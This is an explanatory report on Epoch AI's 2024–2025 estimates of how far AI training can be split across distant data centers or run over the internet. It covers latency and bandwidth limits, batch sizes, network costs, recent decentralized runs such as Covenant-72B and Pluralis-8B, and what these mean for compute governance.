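# Epoch AI's analyses of how far decentralized AI training can scale, 2024 to 2025

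## What did Epoch set out to estimate, and why does it matter where a model is trained?

Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips working together, which they have usually kept in one place. Between August 2024 and December 2025, the research institute Epoch AI examined whether one company could spread a training run of the largest size over data centers hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart, and whether many separate owners could carry out such a run together over the ordinary internet. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a company could do it, at a network cost that is small compared with the cost of the data centers. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI judged internet training technically feasible too, but thought its organizers unlikely to gather enough computing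 power to match the largest companies this decade.

Epoch, a nonprofit, began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models, and it now keeps public databases of models, chips and data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Most of its money comes from grants and donations. Epoch AI's *Support us* also discloses contracts with AI companies such as Google and with government agencies. Epoch studies this question with calculations rather than experiments because testing the limits directly would take millions of chips, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) explain in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*.

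Epoch measures the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest known run in a 2026 Epoch AI summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a single H100 would take about 8,000 years to do the same training. Finishing within a few months requires a great many chips and the electricity to run them. Epoch's 2025 work cites projections that one training cluster could draw 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can generate. Few places could supply that much power, which is the main reason for a company to consider training across several sites.

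### One training step

A language model's parameters are a very large set of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Training adjusts them in small steps. In each step the chips process a batch, a portion of the training data that may hold millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the chips measure how far off the predictions are. Then they work backward through the model to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error.

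A large run splits this work among several copies of the model. Each copy processes its own part of the batch and computes its own gradient. The copies then synchronize, meaning they combine their gradients into one. Every copy makes the same change to its parameters, which keeps the copies identical, and the next batch can start.

A copy of the model that finishes its share of a batch early has to wait for the others, because the next gradient depends on the parameters as updated after the whole batch. Epoch AI counts about 235,000 updates for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million. Over 100 days, that would be one update every 37 seconds. For a far larger hypothetical run, on 2,000 trillion tokens, Epoch AI expects about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds for 100 days. The chips that jointly hold one copy of the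 model communicate much more often than that, because they exchange intermediate results within each step.

### Bandwidth and latency

How long an exchange takes depends on the connection's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the connection carries per second, and latency is the delay before even a very small message arrives.

Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometers apart each hold a copy of a model with 10 billion parameters and send the gradient as one 16-bit number per parameter. The gradient is then 160 gigabits, which takes 16 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Light in glass fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so the latency is only about 5 milliseconds, and nearly all of the delay comes from limited bandwidth. A hundred such connections in parallel would cut the 16 seconds to 0.16 seconds, but the latency would stay the same because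 even a single bit takes 5 milliseconds to arrive.

A company can therefore solve a bandwidth problem by laying more fiber, but it can't reduce latency below a minimum, because signals can't travel faster than light does in fiber, which is about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Equipment adds to the delay. As Ege Erdil of Epoch explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, each connection that data passes through adds a fixed delay, and longer routes have more connections.

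### Dividing the work among chips

Whether bandwidth or latency matters more depends on how developers divide the work. In data parallelism, the approach described above, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that, unlike in the alternatives, the groups need to communicate only once per step, just before the parameters change, though they exchange a large amount of data when they do.

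Tensor parallelism divides the work into much smaller pieces. A model consists of layers, which process the data one after another, mostly by multiplying large matrices. Tensor parallelism splits a single multiplication among several chips, which have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications. Epoch's example is a model with 120 layers and two multiplications per layer, in which the data passes through the layers once forward and once backward. That makes 480 exchanges in every step, each of which has to finish before the next can begin. At 9 microseconds each, Epoch's figure for neighboring chips, they add about 4 milliseconds. Between the two sites in the example above, they would add 2.4 seconds, and adding more fiber would not reduce that delay.

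Pipeline parallelism lies between the two. One group of chips holds the first layers, another group the next ones, and each passes its output down the line. This needs fewer exchanges than tensor parallelism, but it leaves chips idle while they wait for work to reach them. Developers reduce the idle time by cutting the batch into smaller pieces that follow each other through the line. With N stages and m pieces, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the idle share in a simple schedule at (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m). Four stages that handle a batch in one piece stand idle 75% of the time; with twelve pieces the figure falls to 20%. Distance makes this harder to manage, since every crossing from one stage to the next adds its own delay. (A fourth method, expert parallelism, applies to models that send each token to one of several specialized sub-networks. It requires communication in every layer.)

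Data parallelism is therefore the easiest method to use over long distances. A company can use the methods that need more communication inside each data center and send only gradients over the long-distance network. However, every site must hold the whole model. Data centers can do this but most home computers can't, so some groups that train over the internet have also worked on pipeline methods.

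### Why sites cannot simply synchronize less often

The number of steps in a run equals the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. Larger batches therefore mean fewer steps and fewer exchanges between distant sites, but enlarging them only helps up to a point. Each batch is a sample used to estimate the best direction in which to change the parameters, and once that estimate is fairly precise, more data barely improves it.

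The point at which this happens is the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, define it through a trade-off. Let D be the number of tokens and S the number of steps that a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Each has a minimum, D_min and S_min, but no run can reach both. At batch size B, with critical batch size B_crit, the two quantities are:

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

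S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

| Batch size | Tokens needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ of critical | 1.25 × minimum | 5 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| 4 × critical | 5 × minimum | 1.25 × minimum |

Larger batches are worthwhile up to the critical size. Going from a quarter of the critical size to the full critical size cuts training steps by 60% and requires 60% more data. Quadrupling the batch again cuts the remaining steps by only 37.5% and multiplies the data, and with it the training compute, by 2.5. The largest batch the hardware can manage may therefore be a poor choice, according to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026). The tradeoff worsens gradually, however, and the exact threshold is a convention. Bergsma and colleagues mention other researchers who set it where the data requirement reaches 1.2 times the minimum, which on the same curve is a batch one-fifth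 as large.

The critical batch size grows more slowly than the amount of training data. Epoch, relying on *Power Lines*, assumes it grows roughly with the square root of the data. Four times the data then allows batches twice as large, so the run still needs twice as many steps. If the run can't last longer, the sites have half as much time between exchanges. Larger runs are in this respect harder to spread out. It is less certain how much harder, because Bergsma and colleagues fitted their curves to models with at most a few billion parameters, and a run on 2,000 trillion tokens lies far outside that range.

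All this holds for ordinary training, in which the copies synchronize at every step. Under DiLoCo, an important method for training over the internet, each site takes many steps alone before it synchronizes. This changes the training procedure and can reduce performance somewhat.

### One campus, several sites or the internet

A model can be trained in three settings, which differ in where the chips are and who owns them. In single-campus training, one company trains the model in one building or several neighboring ones. In multi-site training, one company splits the run among distant data centers connected by dedicated fiber. In internet training, many owners contribute computers that exchange data over ordinary internet connections.

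Epoch uses "decentralized training" for both multi-site and internet training. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) reserve "decentralised" for runs on computers that a community provides, and call a company's multi-site runs "distributed". They rightly complain that policy debates often conflate the two. In one of their examples, xAI trained Grok 3 in a single location. In another, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, though the distances between them are not public. In a third, contributors on different continents trained INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model from the startup Prime Intellect. Even that run had an organizer, and Kryś and colleagues knew of no training system in 2025 that worked entirely without central coordination.

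### The premise of compute governance

Where a model is trained matters to governments because of compute governance, the idea of regulating AI by tracking or controlling the chips and computing sites that developers use for training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for it. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard for a government to control because anyone can copy them easily. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Their owner can keep others from using them, an inspector can count them, and only a handful of companies can make the advanced ones. Training a frontier model, one of the largest of its time, takes thousands of chips in a large data center that uses a conspicuous amount of power. By one estimate that the paper cites, only about 140 data centers above 100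 megawatts existed in 2023.

Later figures support the ownership part of the premise. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch has no powers of inspection, but it tracks them with satellite images and building permits.

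The weaker part is the assumption that the chips must sit together. Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that developers typically concentrate their computing clusters in large data centers to limit communication overhead. Better engineering could remove that reason. Multi-site training would weaken the assumption only in part, because a regulator would have more places to watch, but each would still be large and the same company would be responsible for all of them. Internet training at the frontier would scatter both the sites and the owners. Epoch AI observes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind the largest companies. Laws that set thresholds in training compute also depend on this, to the extent that someone must be able to find the training run.

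### The four analyses

Epoch approached the subject in four works, the first two of which treated distance as one constraint among several.

- 20 August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*: can training compute keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, given the limits on power, chips, data and latency?
- November 2024, the data movement paper by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph: how large can a run of fixed duration become before the movement of data within and between chips holds it back?
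- 28 October 2025, the 10-gigawatt design by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov for Epoch AI: can a company train one model across some two dozen distant sites, and what would the network cost?
- 29 December 2025, the internet training article by Sevilla for Epoch AI: how large a model can many owners train together over ordinary connections?

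## Can one company split a frontier training run across distant data centers?

In its August 2024 report, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. It estimated the power for such a run from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips that needed about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected better chips to cut the power requirement by a factor of 4, lower-precision arithmetic by 2 and longer training by 3. The run would therefore need about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or about 6 gigawatts.

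Epoch expected the largest US campuses to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A company that combined data centers in several regions could use 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Epoch's central estimate for a training network spread across distant data centers was 8 gigawatts. It assumed that US data center capacity would grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, and that uses other than AI would take 60. The company with the most chips might hold a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and devote 80% of its share to one run, which is about 26% of that 30 gigawatts. Small errors in the forecasts of total capacity and non-AI use matter because the 30 gigawatts are the difference between these two larger numbers. Epoch assumed that other uses would grow by 8% a year but cited forecasts of up to 11%. At 11%,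 they would take about 69 gigawatts, and the largest run would get 5 or 6, hardly more than one very large campus.

Distance would barely limit runs of this size. Epoch considered an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop joining the main US data center regions, which is a high estimate. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to circle it, and Epoch assumed each synchronization needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would then have time for 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule, uses 20 training tokens per parameter, and training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Latency would therefore allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 30 times the most that Epoch thought power would allow.

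Bandwidth is a tighter limit, but a company can buy more of it. A leading network switch in 2024 carried 51.2 terabits per second. At that rate, sites would need about 5 seconds to synchronize a model with 16 trillion parameters, which caps a 300-day run at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch thought that companies could use 8 to 32 switches per connection, and that switches would become 7 to 17 times faster by 2030. It therefore estimated a bandwidth of 4 to 20 petabits (thousands of terabits) per second, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, though power would probably limit training first.

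### Limits inside the cluster

Data movement limits a run even at a single site, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for runs of three months.

As a run grows, developers spread it over more chips, and each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Small pieces are inefficient because the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data movement. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations and moves about 3d² numbers to and from the chip's memory, so halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement only by four. Below about 900 rows, an H100 spends more time moving data than calculating. Traffic between chips causes a similar problem. In the simulations, H100 clusters fell below 80% of a single chip's efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. A company could train beyond that scale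 by buying more chips and accepting that each would do less.

More chips would not help against what Epoch calls the latency wall. Let N be the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens and t the duration of the run. With 20 tokens per parameter, the run needs 20N/B steps, so each step can last at most t × B/(20N). Each step also has a minimum duration, because tensor parallelism requires four successive exchanges per layer (480 in the 120-layer example above), each with its own delay. The run is possible only if these delays fit into the time available:

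4 × layers × latency ≤ t × B / (20 × N)

Solving for N gives the largest model that the company can train in the time:

N ≤ t × B / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI assumed a three-month training run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

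This ceiling depends heavily on the batch size. Training compute grows with the square of N under the 20-token rule, so doubling the batch size raises the ceiling fourfold. Epoch's batch size of 4 million tokens matches GPT-3's. DeepSeek-V3's batches were up to 16 times larger, which would raise the ceiling about 250-fold if nothing else changed. But larger models usually have more layers, which lowers the ceiling. Epoch's August 2024 report accounted for the extra layers, assumed batches of 60 million tokens, and put the ceiling between 2 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³² FLOP.

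Larger batches also let training runs grow further before they lose efficiency, because each chip still gets a large piece of data. Under one published rule for how fast batches can grow, Epoch found that efficiency would begin to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

Neither limit prevents a company from training across distant sites if it keeps tensor parallelism inside each data center. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that data parallelism between the sites adds the network's latency only twice per batch. However, splitting a run doesn't remove the limits, because the same number of chips still has to share each batch.

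### The 10-gigawatt design

In October 2025, Epoch AI found 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of unused capacity each. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, generates only 2% of what it could produce in a year. Epoch imagined a data center beside every plant and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber joining them.

Ten gigawatts could power about 51,000 of Nvidia's NVL72 server racks. Each rack holds 72 chips, and all the racks together have a peak speed of about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Epoch assumed that training would achieve 30% of this peak, which is normal for large runs. In 100 days the cluster would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times as many as the Grok 4 run. That is enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

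Epoch extrapolated a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for this run, which corresponds to one update every 4.8 seconds. Epoch wanted synchronization to add no more than 5% to that interval, or about a quarter of a second.

To synchronize, each site cuts its gradient into pieces and passes them to its neighbors on the ring, which add their own values and send the sums onward. Once a piece includes the contributions of all 23 sites, it continues around the ring until every site has a copy. Each connection carries about as much data in each direction as the whole gradient contains. With 16 bits for each of 72 trillion parameters, that is about 1.15 petabits. At 6 petabits per second, the transfer takes 190 milliseconds, and latency adds 24 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every synchronization, the run would take less than five days longer.

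Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It is nevertheless cheap compared with the data centers it would connect:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber and installation | 4,800 km × about $60,000 | $290 million |
| Switches | 23 sites × 240 × about $21,600 | $120 million |
| Whole network | | $410 million |
| Data center construction | 10,000 megawatts × about $9 million | $90 billion |
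| Server racks | 51,000 × $3 million | $150 billion |

Epoch's network budget is probably too low because it has no separate entry for optical transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each connection in the design has about 7,500 channels, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, for a total of about 350,000 across the network. At $10,000 each, a price chosen here for illustration, they would bring the cost of the network to almost $4 billion. That is nearly ten times Epoch's figure but still less than 2% of the $240 billion for construction and servers, so the conclusion that the network is affordable would still hold.

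### Which assumptions matter most

The batch size matters more. Epoch's figure of 1.1 billion tokens is 17 times DeepSeek-V3's maximum and comes from a curve that Bergsma and colleagues fitted to far smaller models. If batches could not usefully grow beyond DeepSeek's 63 million tokens, the run would need 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds, and pausing for 0.21 seconds after each would add almost 80 days. More fiber would help only up to a point, because the 24-millisecond latency alone is 9% of the time between updates. With unlimited bandwidth, the company could stay within Epoch's 5% as long as batches held at least 110 million tokens. The design could therefore work with batches about a tenth the size Epoch assumes, if the company paid for much more bandwidth.

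Other assumptions are pessimistic. Chips don't have to sit idle during synchronization, because a site can start sending the gradients for the model's last layers while it is still computing those for the earlier ones. Epoch also assumed that the whole run would be pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In practice, much of the computing would go into generating synthetic data and into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Both are easier to split across sites than pretraining.

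Epoch AI assumed that engineers had already solved the problem of coordinating the chips within each data center, and didn't model what happens there. But the run is larger than the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected H100 clusters to lose efficiency. The much larger batches and the newer servers, which closely link 72 chips instead of 8, would help, but Epoch did not calculate by how much.

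Reliability is also uncertain. Epoch calculated that correcting transmission errors would take only about a millisecond per synchronization. It acknowledged that long-distance links add points of failure, but didn't estimate how often a site or cable would fail. When all sites synchronize at every step, a failure at one stops the others or forces them to continue without it. Methods such as DiLoCo, which let sites train for longer between synchronizations, could reduce this problem.

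The 23 plants have 10,031 megawatts of unused capacity in total, and the design needs practically all of it, but that power may not be for sale. Epoch thought it unlikely that these particular plants would be ready to supply that much, and used them only to indicate how much power the region might have. The unused capacity is also measured over a year, and some of it is unavailable when demand peaks and the grid needs plants like Rock Springs. Epoch cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they reduced their consumption for about 22 hours a year. A multi-site run could shift work away from a site during such hours, but this would require agreements with many utilities.

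### When a company would choose several sites

Epoch expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get one, because it is simpler to run and has fewer links that can fail. Building on many sites means dealing with different permitting rules and finding skilled workers in each place, as well as getting permits to lay fiber across state lines. A campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method designed for separate sites as well as new methods that need constant communication, which separate sites could not run. When Epoch wrote, the developer Crusoe was building a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that it said could grow to 10 gigawatts.

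The arguments for using several sites mostly concern the power supply. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than planned, whereas several smaller customers would be easier to replace. Sudden changes in a 10-gigawatt campus's consumption could also destabilize the surrounding grid. Even the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. Some companies generate their own electricity, but in 2025 Epoch knew of no AI data center that planned to generate more than a gigawatt off the grid.

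Epoch expects companies to use several sites when they can't get enough power at one. For clusters above 10 gigawatts, it thinks they will prefer a network of sites, each with between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. It gives no firm threshold for clusters between 1 and 10 gigawatts, where the choice would depend on what local utilities could offer.

### What companies have done

Google has split training runs between data centers since at least its Gemini Ultra model of 2023. The model's technical report mentions "multiple data centers" but gives no distances. For the later Gemini 2.5, Google divided the training data among several buildings, as in Epoch's design. Epoch suspects that Google used two to four buildings, close together and perhaps on one campus. These runs show that data parallelism between buildings works for leading models, but they are weak evidence about long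 distances.

A much smaller test provides better evidence on distance. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Together, the sites' 3,072 chips processed data at over 96% of the speed of the same number of chips at a single site. The software let communication within and between the sites overlap, which supports Epoch's view that synchronization need not leave chips idle. But Epoch's design has about 1,200 times as many chips, 23 sites instead of two, and a model over 200 times larger. Nvidia was also demonstrating its own software.

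Microsoft has built the closest thing to Epoch's network. In October 2025, it opened a data center in Atlanta as part of its Fairwater program and connected it to another in Wisconsin, TechInformed reported. The dedicated network between its AI sites had grown by 120,000 miles of fiber within a year, and Microsoft was building more sites. The company designed the sites to work together on single, very large AI workloads, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft clearly considers multi-site training worth a large investment, but its announcement described the network's purpose and not the results of a particular run, so it doesn't show how efficiently the sites work on one model.

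Single campuses are also still growing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the Atlanta site alone could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, and that the Wisconsin site could do so over 225 times a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 100-day run in Wisconsin could use roughly 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 30 times as much as Grok 4's training and almost a third as much as the run in Epoch's design. A company with such a campus could train much larger models than those of 2025 without splitting the work.

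Even so, equipment makers are preparing for more multi-site clusters. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reported that Google, Cisco and Marvell were pursuing networks that join data centers in different regions. They were doing so because clusters of more than 100,000 chips were outgrowing the power and cooling of individual data centers, the same reason Epoch had given two years earlier.

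## Can many owners train a frontier model together over the internet?

Epoch's researchers have disagreed about this. Ege Erdil told Transformer in 2025 that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. In December 2025, Jaime Sevilla concluded for Epoch AI that training a frontier model over the internet was probably feasible. Part of the disagreement is about hardware, since Sevilla's network could also include thousands of small data centers.

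DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits for each number in the gradient, sending and receiving one gradient for a model of that size would take about 8 days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. The training run needs about 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years. For each exchange to finish within ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million parameters.

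### Sending less data

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges. Each node (a participating computer or group of computers) trains alone for many steps, then sends the others the total change in its parameters. The nodes average these changes and start the next round from the result. Douillard and colleagues tested up to 500 local steps between exchanges, with only a small loss in performance. In the example above, that interval would leave 470 exchanges, which would take about 11 years.

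Nodes can also round each number they send to fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits, and a later version of DiLoCo used 4. Epoch AI says this reduces the data sent by a factor of 2 to 4 compared with 32 bits, but the factor should be 4 for 8 bits and 8 for 4 bits. Using 4 bits would shorten the 11 years to about 16 months.

A third method is to send only the largest changes. If the nodes sent a quarter of the numbers, the 16 months would become 4, not counting the extra bits that identify which numbers they sent. Discarding the rest would distort the training, so each node records what it left out and adds it to its next update, which is called error feedback. Small changes to a parameter that are always in the same direction therefore add up until they are large enough to send.

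Finally, nodes can keep training while they communicate, as in Streaming DiLoCo, where they exchange one portion of the parameters at a time.

### Splitting the model and using reinforcement learning

All these methods require every node to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism, in which each node holds only a few layers, avoids this and becomes easier as models grow. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passed between nodes but quadruples the computation, so communication takes a smaller share of the time.

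The amount of data is still large. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which, without compression, one group of layers would send the next 671 megabits for a text of 4,096 tokens. That would take over three seconds at 200 megabits per second. The researchers, at the startup Pluralis Research, designed the model so that the numbers passed between groups always follow a pattern that sender and receiver both know. A node then sends about 50 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next node can reconstruct the rest exactly.

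Reinforcement learning needs less communication than pretraining because a node with a copy of the model can generate attempts at tasks on its own. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, nodes keep working with a slightly outdated copy while they wait for the new one. Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which over 800 nodes helped to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

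Sending out new copies of the model can also take less bandwidth. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* describes a system called PULSE that sends patches of about 108 megabytes instead of full copies of 14 gigabytes, which cut the required bandwidth from 20 gigabits per second to 0.2. Still, Erdil cautioned in Transformer that researchers understood reinforcement learning less well than pretraining, and Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

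### The cost in performance

DiLoCo wastes some computing, and the waste grows with the number of nodes. In experiments by Charles and colleagues that Epoch AI cites, going from one node to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch extrapolates far beyond eight nodes to estimate a factor of 6 for 10,000 nodes, assuming that every eightfold increase in nodes divides the effective compute by another 1.5.

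Epoch also estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about the same on its index of AI capabilities as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time with similar training compute. This suggests a modest loss in quality from decentralized training, but it is only one comparison, and Qwen2.5-Coder is specialized in programming.

### How far INTELLECT-1's methods could scale

To show that much larger runs are possible, Epoch AI starts from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that took 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. Its nodes took 100 local steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit numbers. Sending only a quarter as many numbers, at 4 bits each, could let the same connections support a model eight times larger. Because a larger model also needs proportionally more data, training it would take 64 times the compute. INTELLECT-1's nodes also spent 7 minutes communicating after every 38 minutes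 of computing. Epoch estimates that doing both at once would allow the model's size to double again, which would quadruple the training compute.

Together, these steps allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only 3% of Grok 4's training compute.

Even that is probably too high by Epoch's own reasoning. A larger run needs a more powerful network to finish in the same time, and a more powerful network completes its local steps sooner. That leaves less computing time during which the nodes can communicate. In Epoch's approximation, a model n times larger multiplies the communication time by n and divides the computing time by n^0.7. Epoch applied this to the final doubling but not to the eightfold increase before it. Applied to both, the largest model is the one for which the two times are equal:

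7/8 × n = 38 / n^0.7

Epoch's example yields a model about 9 times larger than INTELLECT-1, which would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Raising the number of local steps from 100 to 500 would increase the training compute to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching the frontier would therefore take faster connections or stronger compression than the example assumes.

### Covenant-72B

A run that ended in early 2026 used both. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. The startup Covenant AI organized the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power.

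The nodes divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, with error feedback for the rest. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Nodes computed for 20 minutes (30 local steps) and then communicated for 70 seconds on average. They spent 94.5% of their time computing, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

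The connections were probably faster than the paper suggests. Lidin and colleagues say each node was limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits, which would take over two minutes to upload at that speed, and each node also had to download the updates of all the others. The times would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a node's eight chips. The downloads are also a problem for larger networks, because each node has more to download whenever another joins.

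Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, so the organizers needed protection against careless or dishonest participants. Their software tested updates by applying them to the model and measuring whether its errors fell. Participants received a negative score if their update helped more on random data than on the data assigned to them, which suggested copying. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but never more than 20 at once. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centers, so the run did not test Erdil's claim about ordinary computers.

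Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two of similar size that companies or research groups had each trained in a single cluster. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on exam questions (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande). The compute figures again assume 6 operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Setting | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
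|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 0.6 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | One cluster | 5.5 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | One cluster | 8.4 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is about as good as K2 and was trained with slightly less compute. The models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does rule out a very large loss of quality with 20 nodes. The comparison models are also old (Llama 2 came out in 2023). Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

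### Pluralis-8B

The Pluralis run came closer to testing ordinary computers. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 contributor nodes, most of them using consumer graphics cards, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Nodes joined and left constantly, yet Avraham and colleagues found that the network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100s training a similar model.

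Each node held one of seven groups of layers. Nodes with the same layers trained separately and averaged a random 5% of their parameters in the background every 20 steps. The model's errors fell almost as fast as in a centralized reference run. But the reference run used the same compression and averaging, so the comparison measures only the effect of unreliable, scattered hardware, not the effect of those methods.

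The run was small, at 3 × 10²² FLOP, about half of INTELLECT-1's training compute. It also relied on its organizer, Pluralis, which ran the first and last groups of layers on its own machines, which made up 30% of the network's capacity, and supplied four nodes for each of the other groups. These contributors had better equipment than most households, since Pluralis required 80 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second.

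Pluralis allowed about 60 contributors at a time and turned away 404 of the 612 computers or networks that applied. More contributors would not have made the run much faster, because the last group of layers limited its speed. Pluralis chose not to add machines to that group because, with more copies of those layers, the parameters might have drifted apart.

These two runs support Sevilla's claim about bandwidth, at least for models of up to 72 billion parameters. Both used far fewer nodes than a frontier run would need.

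### Who would supply the computing power?

Sevilla's doubts are mostly about the supply of chips. By December 2025, the largest internet pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, at least 800 times less than Grok 4. But the compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

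Epoch doubts that the networks can grow for so long. Enough chips exist, because the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s and the largest data center held less than 2% of them. But most chips belong to a few large companies, which can build their own data centers and have little reason to train over the internet. Epoch therefore looked at what earlier networks had assembled.

Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that would be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do the same amount of computation in under two days. The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centers, enough to train a model with 3 ×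 10²⁷ FLOP.

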